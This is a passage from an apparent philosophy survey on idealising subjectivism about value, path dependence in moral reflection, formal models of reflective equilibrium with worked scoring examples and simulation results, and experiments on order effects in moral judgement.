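| Misleading grammar | Expecting similar sentences to work in the same way | Describing how we use the words removes the confusion, one case at a time, while building theories may deepen it |
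| Verbal disputes | Using one word in different ways | Quick success with the verbal part, while real disagreements remain and become clearer |
| Heuristics and overfitting | Treating the output of a fallible rule of thumb as data | Little help, and possibly harm, unless people identify the heuristic and discount its errors |
| Evolutionary debunking | Values that spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce | Can correct particular values by using others, but fails if all of them are unreliable |
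| Status and missing feedback | Rewards for admired views, with no test that exposes false ones | Little help for most people, and possibly more extreme views, unless the group rewards finding mistakes |

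## Arguments over whether idealised reflection sets the standard for values

Evolution, status and bad heuristics can all explain why somebody holds a value, but calling the value a mistake requires a standard. Many philosophers who doubt that there are independent moral facts to use as the standard have settled on a similar alternative. They hold that something is good for a person if a fully informed, coherent version of her would want it for her as she actually is.

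Idealising subjectivism holds that a thing is good because a fully informed person would want it. This gives reflection a larger role than a realist would. A realist might also consult the fully informed person, but only as we consult a good doctor, who detects an illness that was already there.

### Five versions of the view

The philosopher David Lewis stated the view as a definition in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), which first appeared in 1989. On his definition, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then had to explain who "we" are, what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, and whether the definition holds necessarily. Other philosophers have answered these questions very differently.

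In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed idealising a separate observer rather than the person whose values are in question. An act is right, he argued, if any ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly at once, has no personal stake and no passions about the people involved, and is consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary human being. The same standard would therefore apply to the shopkeeper's daughter and to a neighbour who pities the burglar.

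Richard Brandt applied the standard to individuals in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which of a person's desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which she repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind when they matter. A man who fears dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear by reminding himself, each time he meets a dog, how rarely they bite. Brandt wanted the process to work through facts and logic alone, without praise, blame or any appeal to values.

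But what a fully informed person wants for herself may not suit her actual, less informed self. She has no use for a map, for instance, because she already knows the way. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what she would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew all about his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him.

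Lewis's answers are fairly modest. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person has imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means fully imagining what having it would be like. If people's dispositions differ enough, the "we" in Lewis's account can shrink to the speaker alone.

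Michael Smith's part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) starts from a puzzle about motivation. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, and judging an act right seems to give a person some motive to do it. But motives require desires, and beliefs and desires are separate, so it is hard to see how a belief could guarantee a desire. Smith's solution is that someone who believes an act is right believes, roughly, that she would desire it under suitable conditions. If she believes this and still feels no inclination to do it, perhaps because she is depressed, she is to that extent irrational.

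In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith described a fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has worked her desires into a unified whole. He held that moral claims are true only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, and he expected that they would. Lewis's theory doesn't require this convergence.

### What the view explains

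If whatever a person approves of were automatically right for her, nobody could be wrong about values. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this would make moral progress impossible and reflection pointless, since everyone would already be as wise as they could be. Idealising subjectivists can say that people are wrong when they want something their idealised selves wouldn't want for them.

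The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described the view as roughly his best guess about the foundations of ethics. In a 2021 essay, he set out the kinds of mistake it can explain. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but aliens built the puppy, and it feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays a little for each swap and ends up with the ticket she started with. Each of them seems to be making a mistake, and we can say so without claiming that moral facts exist independently of what people want.

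Lewis saw it as an advantage that the theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, and so requires only things we have reason to believe in anyway. The theory also fits what people do when they are unsure, which is to ask what they would think if they weren't so angry or understood the situation better.

The obvious objection is that, on this view, some horrible people make no mistake. A man who delights in torture might go on delighting in it however much he learned, and his desires might be consistent with one another. Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. Many defenders accept this consequence. Several other objections concern whether ideal reflection can set a standard at all, even one that varies from person to person.

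### Enoch's watch

David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) what reason a subjectivist has to prefer improved desires to the ones people already have. If you use a watch to find out the time, it makes sense to repair it, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be slow, so repairing it couldn't make it more accurate. Subjectivists think that our desires make things good. Enoch argued that they therefore have no more reason to improve those desires than you would have to repair that watch, unless they tacitly assume independent facts about value that improved desires would track more accurately.

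Enoch also considered whether idealising is justified because idealised desires match our judgements about particular cases much better than actual desires do. He replied that many other theories constructed for the purpose would do so too, so a good match isn't enough. Another possible reason is that we trust our desires more when we are well informed. Enoch attributed this to an assumption in ordinary moral thought that there are independent values to detect. He conceded that a subjectivist could call that assumption confused and propose replacing the ordinary concept of value with a better one. This is a large concession because, as Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories as proposals of this kind.

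Sobel's main reply is that the facts idealisation helps people get right are facts about what the options are like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and they vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They do this to make sure she is responding to the ice cream, and they don't need to know the answer in advance or think that one flavour is best apart from her liking it. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart may not know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she doesn't want the marriage as it would really be. Subjectivists think that people benefit from getting what they want, so they have good reason to give authority to desires based on an accurate view of their objects.

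Sobel also doubts that subjectivists secretly choose idealised desires to get the answers they already believe in. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, which would make idealised desires a strange choice for anyone trying to rig a theory. Sobel also rejects Enoch's assumption that only a person's actual desires can connect her to her own good without alienating her from it. Visitors who ask locals where to eat don't feel alienated from a good dinner because they needed information to want it. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he returned to the fact that subjectivists who idealise let only some of our responses count.

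I think Sobel's answer is right about information, and it seems to cover the daughter's case. If the sceptics about free will are right, the man she wants to punish has a power that the man in the cell never had. But the ice-cream taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and the test only told her which one that was. It is less clear how an accurate picture of the options should settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. Sobel's answer also gives us no reason to make a person's desires coherent, or to prefer what she wants when calm to what she wants when angry, though most versions of the view include improvements like these.

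### Too many experiences for one person

Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all argued that nobody could form an accurate picture of every life open to her. Sobel's example is the first kiss. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone, and you could learn that about one of them at most.

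The problem also arises when someone compares whole lives. For example, a woman deciding whether to become a nun or a surgeon will find the convent very quiet if she tries surgery first, and may find the operating theatre unbearable if she tries the convent first. We could imagine that she forgets the first life before starting the second and recovers all her memories at the end. But she would then be unlike anyone who had lived only one of those lives, because she would remember both.

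Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would have to be so different from us that its authority becomes doubtful. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which it can describe to him only as a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. It adds that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The being may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have become an alien whose tastes have nothing to do with him. Similarly, few people deciding whether to put a dog down would consult a galaxy-sized mind made by improving that dog.

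A defender of the view can require less than full information. As Sobel notes, Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams only the absence of false beliefs. To choose between two jobs, a person needs a good idea of what they are like, which she can often get by talking to people who do them. This reply seems good for everyday choices, but it works less well for deciding what to value in general, because somebody has to decide which information is relevant. The same information can also lead a person to different values, depending on the order in which she gets it.

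### One reader, two orders

Nora has inherited £100,000 and can't decide whether to give it to her nieces or to a charity that prevents malaria. She is drawn to the principle that family comes first and also to the principle that everyone counts equally. She has two books to read.

The first book argues for impartiality. You would ruin your coat to save a child drowning in front of you, and a child far away matters just as much. The book adds that we have especially strong feelings for relatives only because evolution favoured such feelings, so we should discount them. The second book argues for loyalty. It claims that we owe most of our duties to people as their parents, aunts or friends, and that someone who cares no more for her niece than for a stranger has lost something important. It adds that impartial principles appeal mainly to people who have learned to ignore these ties.

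If Nora reads the book on impartiality first, she learns to distrust her feelings about her family. The book on loyalty appeals to those feelings, so it makes little impression on her, and the charity gets the money. If she reads the book on loyalty first, she learns to distrust principles that leave out personal ties. When she later reads about the drowning child, she still agrees that she would save him, but she thinks this is because he is in front of her and depends on her. She sees no reason to extend the duty to strangers, so her nieces get the money.

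Suppose each principle starts with five points of support. A book adds three points to its principle if Nora reads it without suspicion, but only one if she has already learned from the other book to discount that kind of argument.

| | Family comes first | Everyone counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5 | 5 |
| Impartiality, then loyalty | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Loyalty, then impartiality | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

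In either order, she has read the same two books and knows the same facts. Her principle fits her judgements about cases, and rereading the books doesn't move her because she already has an answer to the other side. If she had weighed each book independently, both principles would have ended on eight points in either order, and she would still be undecided. The order matters because she uses the views she already holds to judge new arguments. People who seek wide reflective equilibrium do this all the time, and it would be odd to tell them to stop. Simulations can show how often such path dependence prevents convergence under given assumptions.

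A defender could say that a fully informed Nora would also know that reading the books in the other order would have led her to the opposite conclusion. This should probably make her less confident. But the Nora who favours the charity and the Nora who favours her nieces might each conclude that she was lucky to read the right book first. If both lose confidence instead, they may return to five points each, without an answer about the money.

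Different people may also reach different end points. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this non-convergence a recurring problem for theories of this kind. A relativist can accept that different things are valuable relative to different people, but that doesn't tell Nora which of her two possible selves to follow, since she is one person.

### Choosing a procedure

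One reading order may be better than the other, or perhaps Nora should alternate chapters. Carlsmith argues that every way of making this choice has a problem.

She could look for a procedure that is best whatever she values. Full information is the most plausible candidate, because it leaves nothing more to find out. But it doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong feeling about a case. Scientists may have reason to prefer simple theories if the truth in science is often simple, but that reason doesn't carry over to values if there are no independent truths about value. People who recommend empathy and calm are also relying on their own values, even if both sound like neutral improvements. Someone else might think that we see injustice most clearly when we are angry.

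Nora could instead use whatever procedure she actually prefers. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for giving AI systems their goals, partly takes this approach by appealing to what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. But she may be as undecided about procedures as she is about the money. This approach would also put her opinions about how to reflect beyond criticism, though they could be as confused as her other opinions. A member of a strict sect might prefer to reflect without reading anything by an outsider, and whatever he concluded would then count as his idealised values.

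One objection is that he wouldn't choose this procedure if he thought about it properly. We could instead use the procedure that an idealised version of him would choose, but we would first have to decide how to idealise him. Carlsmith compares this with telling a group that is divided about voting systems to hold a vote under the best one. We could also require that people approve of a procedure after going through it, but this requirement is too easy to satisfy. Someone could brainwash Nora into wanting only paperclips and into thinking that the brainwashing had helped her see the truth.

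The most promising reply is that all inquiry involves some circularity. Scientists check instruments with other instruments, and microscopes are still useful. Similarly, if Nora's favourite procedure would require her to give up something she cherishes, she can sensibly count that against the procedure, adjust it and try again. But scientists can use one microscope to correct another because a bacterium's shape doesn't depend on either. For the idealising subjectivist, the end point of Nora's reflection determines what she should value, and it is hard to say where that end point is, because a billion years of thought might settle the matter differently than a thousand years would.

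### Indeterminacy, passivity and choice

Carlsmith doesn't think this indeterminacy makes the view useless. Some men are bald even though we can't say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Nora's possible idealised selves disagree about the nieces, but probably none of them would spend the inheritance on bricks to eat, so doing that would be a mistake. They might also agree that any of them would decide better than she would tonight without further thought. And perhaps most reasonable procedures lead to much the same values. These points help Nora only where her possible selves agree, so they don't settle who should get the money.

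Another objection would remain even if they all agreed. Carlsmith thinks that idealising subjectivists often treat their true values as something to discover and obey, much as realists do. He calls this attitude passive, a term he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang. On a simple version of the view, Nora should do whatever she would do with full information. When she gets full information and asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would now do. But what she would do is try to do what she should. She could go round in this circle forever, because she never decides anything.

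A subjectivist can escape the circle by basing the view on desires, which mostly arise without our choosing them. A fully informed Nora might simply find that she wants her nieces to have the money. Carlsmith accepts that this works but thinks it leaves something out, because people have conflicting desires and at some point have to take sides. They can't leave this to a hypothetical self, because they would still have to decide whether to follow it. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self's values. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to choose how to respond to it.

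Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose what to treat as authoritative. They can still make ordinary mistakes about how to get what they want, and they can still use idealised selves as advisers. He likes to imagine a ghost version of himself that isn't much cleverer than he is but can go anywhere in space and time, and to which other people's lives are vivid even when he has forgotten them. He would be inclined to listen to its advice. If the ghost copied itself, built a civilisation and became too strange for him to understand, he would trust it less, and whether to follow it would increasingly be up to him.

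But such a choice may be arbitrary. If Nora may pick any adviser she likes, she can pick one who will tell her to keep the money. It would then be almost as hard for her to be wrong about values as it is for someone who thinks her own approval makes things right. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how such choices can be more than arbitrary, though he is moderately optimistic that there is one. One of his readers asked why they need to be more than arbitrary, since our starting desires are arbitrary too and we have nothing else to work from.

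Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, thinks that people reflecting under ideal conditions could go on facing one difficult judgement call after another, instead of finding that the right answers simply stand out, as they may expect. They might have no guarantee that they were reasoning about morality in the right way. With unlimited time, Nora would still have to decide what to read first, which feelings to trust and when to stop. She can't avoid judgement calls by refusing to reflect, because refusing is one too.

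Gloor also criticises an argument that everyone should bet on convergence. According to the argument, if all good procedures lead to the same values, Nora would lose something by sticking to her present convictions, and if they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring to reflection. Gloor replies that she might lose something she cares about. She has little at stake if she is unsure what she values, but if she is deeply convinced that she should help her nieces, an open-ended process that happened to lead elsewhere would be a loss from her present point of view. She could instead choose a conservative procedure, one she expects to leave her firmest convictions alone while it fills in the rest. This would protect her from being talked out of her values by a clever book, but the same kind of procedure would also protect the daughter's wish for the burglar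 to suffer, if that is one of the daughter's firmest convictions.

### Correcting a mistake and changing one's mind

A person's approval of her new values doesn't settle whether reflection corrected her old ones or merely changed them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may decide not to read it, but if she did read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. An egoist converted by an equally effective novel about kindness would be just as pleased with his new values.

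A better test is whether we can identify the mistake without assuming that the new value is right. Alfred was wrong to believe that his puppy had feelings. Francene can see that her preferences cost her money and leave her where she started. The shopkeeper's son can see that his conclusion against all confinement doesn't follow from his argument, whatever he thinks of prisons. His sister's change of heart also passes if her wish depended on a false belief about free will. People can recognise mistakes like these by standards they already accept.

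Nora's change of view fails this test in either reading order, because nobody can point to a fact she got wrong or an inference that fails. A realist could still think that one of the two possible Noras is right about the money. But unless a subjectivist can justify preferring one reading order, he has to say that she changed her mind without correcting a mistake.

Betty's case is harder. She may drop her cause when she learns that she took it up to impress Beatrice, but her motive doesn't show that the cause is bad. Dropping it corrects a mistake if she supported it only because she thought her concern was sincere, but it may be a mistake if she also had good reasons for supporting it.

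Failing the test doesn't prove there was no mistake. Philosophers may take centuries to find the false presupposition behind a value. Until they do, someone may be right to give up the value without being able to say what was wrong with it.

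## Formal models of reflection

Nora's two books could lead her to two different conclusions, but we can't tell from one invented example how often careful reflection has this result. Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't help, because they leave out which judgements or principles a person should adjust, and when. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. Others have since used these rules to simulate thousands of people reflecting.

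### Scoring a person's views

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and a record of which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways, and she may have no view on some sentences. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, called its principles. Its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves.

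A function *Z* gives each pair of commitments and theory a score:

*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. They set how much each of three aims matters:

- **Account** is how well the theory matches the person's current commitments. It equals 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds 1 to *D*. Each sentence that the theory implies but she hasn't accepted adds 0.3.
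- **Systematicity** rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. It equals 1 − ((*P* − 1)/*K*)² for a theory with *P* principles and *K* sentences in its content. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1, even if almost nothing follows from it.
- **Faithfulness** is how much of her starting point she has kept. It equals 1 − (*L*/*N*)², where *L* is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

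Reflection then alternates between two steps. The person first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest *Z*, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest *Z*. If several options tie for the best score, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise the computer picks one at random. She stops at a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. She must eventually reach one because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

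A fixed point isn't always the best combination, because the agent never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues call a combination a "full" reflective equilibrium only if it has the highest possible score and its theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else. When they ran the process from 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of the runs reached the highest possible score, and three quarters of those ended in a full equilibrium.

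### A worked example

Suppose the shopkeeper's daughter wonders when the state should confine people. According to one principle, Desert, it should do so if and only if they deserve it. According to another, Protection, it should do so if and only if this protects others. She hasn't accepted or rejected either principle, but she has views about four cases.

| Should the state confine... | Her view | Desert | Protection |
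|---|---|---|---|
| a burglar who is still dangerous? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| an old killer who can no longer hurt anyone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| a robber who has completely reformed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the carrier of a deadly disease? | Yes | No | Yes |

The two principles and four cases make six sentences, so *N* is 6. We can use the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' examples, which are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

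Desert contradicts her view about the carrier, which adds 1 to *D*. It also implies two sentences she hasn't accepted, Desert itself and the denial of Protection, which together add 0.6. Its account score is therefore 1 − (1.6/6)², or about 0.93. Protection contradicts two of her views, so its *D* is 2.6 and its account score is about 0.81. Both get full marks for systematicity, and she hasn't changed any commitments yet, so the totals are 0.975 for Desert and 0.934 for Protection. She could also treat her four views as four separate principles. That theory would fit her views almost perfectly, but it would score only 0.75 for systematicity and 0.859 in total. No other theory scores higher than Desert, so she adopts it.

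Next she reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts everything Desert implies and decides to release the carrier, her account score is 1, her faithfulness score falls to 1 − (1/6)², and her total is 0.997. If she accepts everything else Desert implies but still wants the carrier confined, her total is 0.990. She therefore gives up the quarantine. Another round changes nothing, and she is in full reflective equilibrium. Account has more weight than faithfulness here. If we swapped the two weights, she would keep both Desert and the quarantine, even though they contradict each other.

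A neighbour shares all the daughter's starting views except that he would release the old killer. Desert contradicts two of his views and Protection only one, so, by the same arithmetic, he adopts Protection and decides to release the robber too. He and the daughter at first disagreed about one case in four, but now they disagree about three cases and both principles, and each is in full reflective equilibrium. If they had at first disagreed only about the carrier, both would have adopted Desert.

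Beisbart and colleagues give an example in which two rival principles fit five starting commitments equally well. Reflection then has two best end points, and a random choice determines which one it reaches. Reversing one of the commitments leaves only one best end point. In another of their examples, a person starts with contradictory commitments and ends with consistent ones, as defenders of the method would hope.

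### How often people would agree

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested how often such disagreements arise. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical connections among seven sentences with no content. For each set, he ran the process from two random starting points, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77 per cent led to only one, and the rest could lead to several because ties were broken at random. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27 per cent) they reached the same one. So even among the runs that went best, nearly three quarters of the pairs ended with different sets of views, though not necessarily in disagreement.

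Freivogel also used a weaker standard, which counts two people's commitments as compatible if they can be combined without contradiction. By this standard, 7 per cent of pairs were compatible before reflection and 31 per cent were compatible after. Reflection made 27 per cent of the initially incompatible pairs compatible, but it also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

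These results varied with the weights:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Same end point | Compatible at start | Compatible at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |

Freivogel thinks systematicity does the most to raise agreement, because it rules out many theories that people could otherwise disagree about. Agreement was highest when systematicity had its highest weight, but raising that weight from 0.20 to 0.35 with faithfulness at 0.10 slightly lowered the share of pairs with the same end point. Giving less weight to faithfulness to starting views also seems to raise agreement. The two effects are hard to separate because the weights must add up to 1, so changing one always changes another.

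But if the agreement comes from a shared preference for simple theories, it is weak evidence that the theories are true. Two people who round every price to the nearest hundred pounds will often agree on a price, whether or not it is accurate.

Some critics of reflective equilibrium fear that it could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 of these random structures and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, with only 22 different sets of final commitments. But in all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in at least one final set and its negation in another. So although few complete sets of views survived, any particular claim could survive with a suitable starting point. Freivogel replies that people who discover such disagreements would have reason to go on reflecting. That seems right, but his simulations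 don't include people learning about each other's views.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) presents a different model, in which ten people consider cases one at a time. A case is a list of features, and a principle consists of a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a principle conflicts with someone's intuition about a case, they can change the typical case, change the limit, ignore the intuition or come back to the case later.

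Suppose Ana and Ben both think a typical wrongful lie is selfish, harmful, unplanned and told to a friend, and that a lie is wrong if it differs from this in at most one feature. They then hear about an unselfish, harmful, planned lie told to a friend. It differs in two features, but both feel that it was wrong. Ana changes her typical wrongful lie to a planned one, while Ben changes his to an unselfish one. Either change leaves only one difference, so their principles now count the lie as wrong. The next lie is selfish, harmful, planned and told to a stranger. It differs from Ana's typical lie in one feature and from Ben's in three, so she condemns it and he doesn't, even though they started with the same principle, heard the same cases in the same order and had the same intuition about the first.

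Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model so that each simulated person would reach an equilibrium, but all ten reached the same one only under very limited and mostly implausible conditions. Even people who shared many things, including their starting principle and their intuitions, could reach different equilibria. Agreement was more likely, though not certain, when everyone had the same intuitions and these clustered around a shared necessary condition. The model may exaggerate disagreement because people in it never reclassify a case, so they can't undo an early choice that later looks unfortunate.

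Freivogel's conclusion sounds more optimistic mainly because he counts partial agreement as a success. Neither model gives much reason to expect that people who reflect separately will reach the same views.

### Coherent and wrong

Agreement wouldn't be worth much if people agreed on something terrible. In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that nothing in Rawls's description of reflective equilibrium rules out a monstrous result. Edward illustrates their worry with a man who judges, in three different crowded places, that he is morally required to kill a few random people there. The man then finds that all three judgements follow from the principle that one must kill a few random people in any crowded place.

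The man gets the highest possible score in Beisbart and colleagues' model. His one principle implies all his starting judgements. Once he accepts it, his scores for account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1, so *Z* is also 1, whatever the weights. The daughter scores slightly lower, at 0.997, because she had to change her mind about the carrier.

Sharon Street discusses a similar figure, Allan Gibbard's perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no mistake about the facts or about what follows from his values. Street thinks that value depends on our attitudes, so she accepts that such a person would be making no mistake, although she doubts that real people are like that. A moral realist would say that he is wrong and that his coherence makes the error harder to correct.

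Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that the killer has considered only his own judgements and a principle that fits them. Beisbart and colleagues' model is narrow, but they suggest widening it by adding a fixed background theory that nothing else may contradict.

Suppose the daughter becomes convinced that nobody deserves confinement, because nobody has the kind of free will that deserving it requires. Desert now implies that the state should confine nobody, which contradicts all four of her views, and its account drops from 0.93 to 0.41. Protection still scores 0.81, so she adopts it and decides to release the old killer and the reformed robber. If the neighbour accepts the same background theory, he still ends up with Protection, and the two now agree about everything.

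The background theory helps the daughter because she already wanted to confine the dangerous burglar and the carrier, and Desert can no longer explain either judgement. The killer in the crowd has no judgements like these that conflict with his principle. He may accept all of physics and psychology and find nothing in them that forbids killing strangers. A background theory that did forbid it would presumably rest on moral judgements he doesn't share. The daughter could also resist the background theory, since any belief can be revised in a real process of wide reflection, and she might reject scepticism about free will because it conflicts with her judgements about desert.

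Another possible reply is to be stricter about which judgements reflection may start from. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* admits only judgements without logical or empirical errors. Knight once accepted this requirement but now doubts it. The requirement wouldn't exclude the killer's judgements anyway, unless he has a fact wrong. Kelly and McGrath's discussion suggests a stricter requirement, that a person start only from judgements she has evidence for. This might exclude the killer's judgements, but somebody would have to determine which moral judgements have evidence behind them before reflection starts, and reflective equilibrium was supposed to help with that.

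### A machine that never announces its answer

Beisbart and colleagues' process always stops, but its final answer can be terrible. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, by contrast, compares philosophy to a machine that reaches the right answer but never indicates that it has.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Normally we wait for it to stop and then read its answer. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a more general kind that can revise its answer. It solves a problem if it makes only finitely many revisions and the last version is correct, even if it runs forever.

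For example, someone could write a program to test Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

1. Write "true".
2. Check 4, then 6, then 8, and so on.
3. If an even number turns out not to be the sum of two primes, replace "true" with "false" and never change it again.

This program is certain to settle on the right answer, because it displays "true" unless it finds a counterexample, and it will eventually find one if the conjecture is false. But someone who sees "true" after a billion checks can't tell whether the conjecture is true or the program just hasn't reached a counterexample yet. A similar program for a conjecture that George Pólya made in 1919 would have displayed "true" until it reached 906,150,257, and then changed to "false".

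Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this. People keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive, and they never know whether they have reached the right answer. The comparison explains how a method could be reliable in the long run but hard to trust at any given moment. For example, we can't tell whether retributivists are already right or whether someone will refute them in a thousand years.

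But we know that the Goldbach program will end up with the right answer only because we can read its instructions and prove it. Nobody can do this for philosophers. They may go back and forth forever or settle permanently on a mistake, and the comparison gives us no reason to think they won't. Philosophy is also worse off than the program in that philosophers can usually reopen a refutation as well as a proof, whereas the program's "false" is final.

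Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **Proposing.** People come up with new ideas, arguments and objections, and some are more likely to occur to them than others.
- **Evaluating.** They judge how good these are.
- **Hidden updating.** What they have heard changes something inside them that nobody can observe, and this affects what they propose and how they evaluate later.

The third part makes path dependence possible, as when Nora's first book changed how she judged the second.

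Beisbart and colleagues' model consists almost entirely of evaluation. Every sentence the person will consider is on the list from the beginning, and no argument changes her weights. Freivogel notes that in this model a person can reach different end points from the same start only through random choices between tied options. His simulations therefore leave out the kind of divergence that Nora's case involves. Baumgaertner and Lassiter come a little closer, because their simulated people meet new cases and change the principles they use to judge later ones.

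Dai uses the three parts to explain why it would be hard to copy philosophical reasoning by machine learning. One could perhaps train a system to evaluate arguments as people do, then search for the arguments it rates highest. But there are few examples of how people come up with new ideas, and no direct record of the hidden changes. A system that left out both might work well for a while and then fail disastrously. One reader proposed building several models of philosophy and checking whether they agree. Dai replied that they might all fail on problems nobody has thought of yet.

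Another reader thought that ordinary probability theory could explain at least the feeling of confusion. Someone who sees a coin land heads 1,000 times becomes almost certain that it always will. If it then lands tails, she becomes less sure what kind of coin it is, and her confusion prompts her to find out more. This is a good account of surprise at an outcome she already knew was possible, but the woman facing two copies of herself has no list of possible answers among which to spread her uncertainty.

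### From simulated people to real ones

A simulation can refute a general claim even if no real person reasons like the people in it. The daughter and her neighbour start with similar views and follow the same rules without making a mistake, yet coherent reflection drives them apart. So coherent reflection does not always bring people with similar views closer together, though some people might expect it to.

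Freivogel's 27 per cent cannot be used to estimate how often real people would agree, because he chose both the starting points and the logical connections at random. Real people share a biology and often an upbringing, so they might start much closer together. But they also think about far more than seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a careful application of reflective equilibrium to a single precautionary principle, which involved more than 100 elements. A list of 100 sentences would allow 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of commitments, since a person can accept, reject or have no view on each. He expects reflection on this scale to produce more ties and more end points. People also argue with each other, which could help them agree or make them more stubborn.

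The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, but the daughter would surely give up her view about the reformed robber before her view about the man who beat her father. Beisbart and colleagues say that degrees of firmness would be straightforward to add. Finding out how firm people's commitments are would take observation.

The weights are harder to justify. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended heavily on the weights and the number of sentences, so they drew no general conclusion about how well it performs. A psychologist could try to infer people's weights from the judgements they give up for the sake of a principle. But if the daughter's choices fitted high faithfulness and low account, we would learn that she is slow to change her mind, but not whether she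 should change it more readily.

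## Experiments on people who reflect

The simulated people in Freivogel's study follow their rules perfectly, but real people forget things, prefer some words to others, and still have the last question in mind when they answer the next one. Experimenters have tested whether training and careful thought protect judgements from these influences, and whether arguments change what people think and do.

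### The order of the cases

Philosophers often test moral principles against invented cases such as the runaway trolley. The order in which someone hears two cases doesn't affect which acts are wrong. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other subjects and people outside universities. Some pairs were trolley problems, some compared careless acts that differed only in whether anyone got hurt, and some compared harming someone with failing to help. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected everyone else's.

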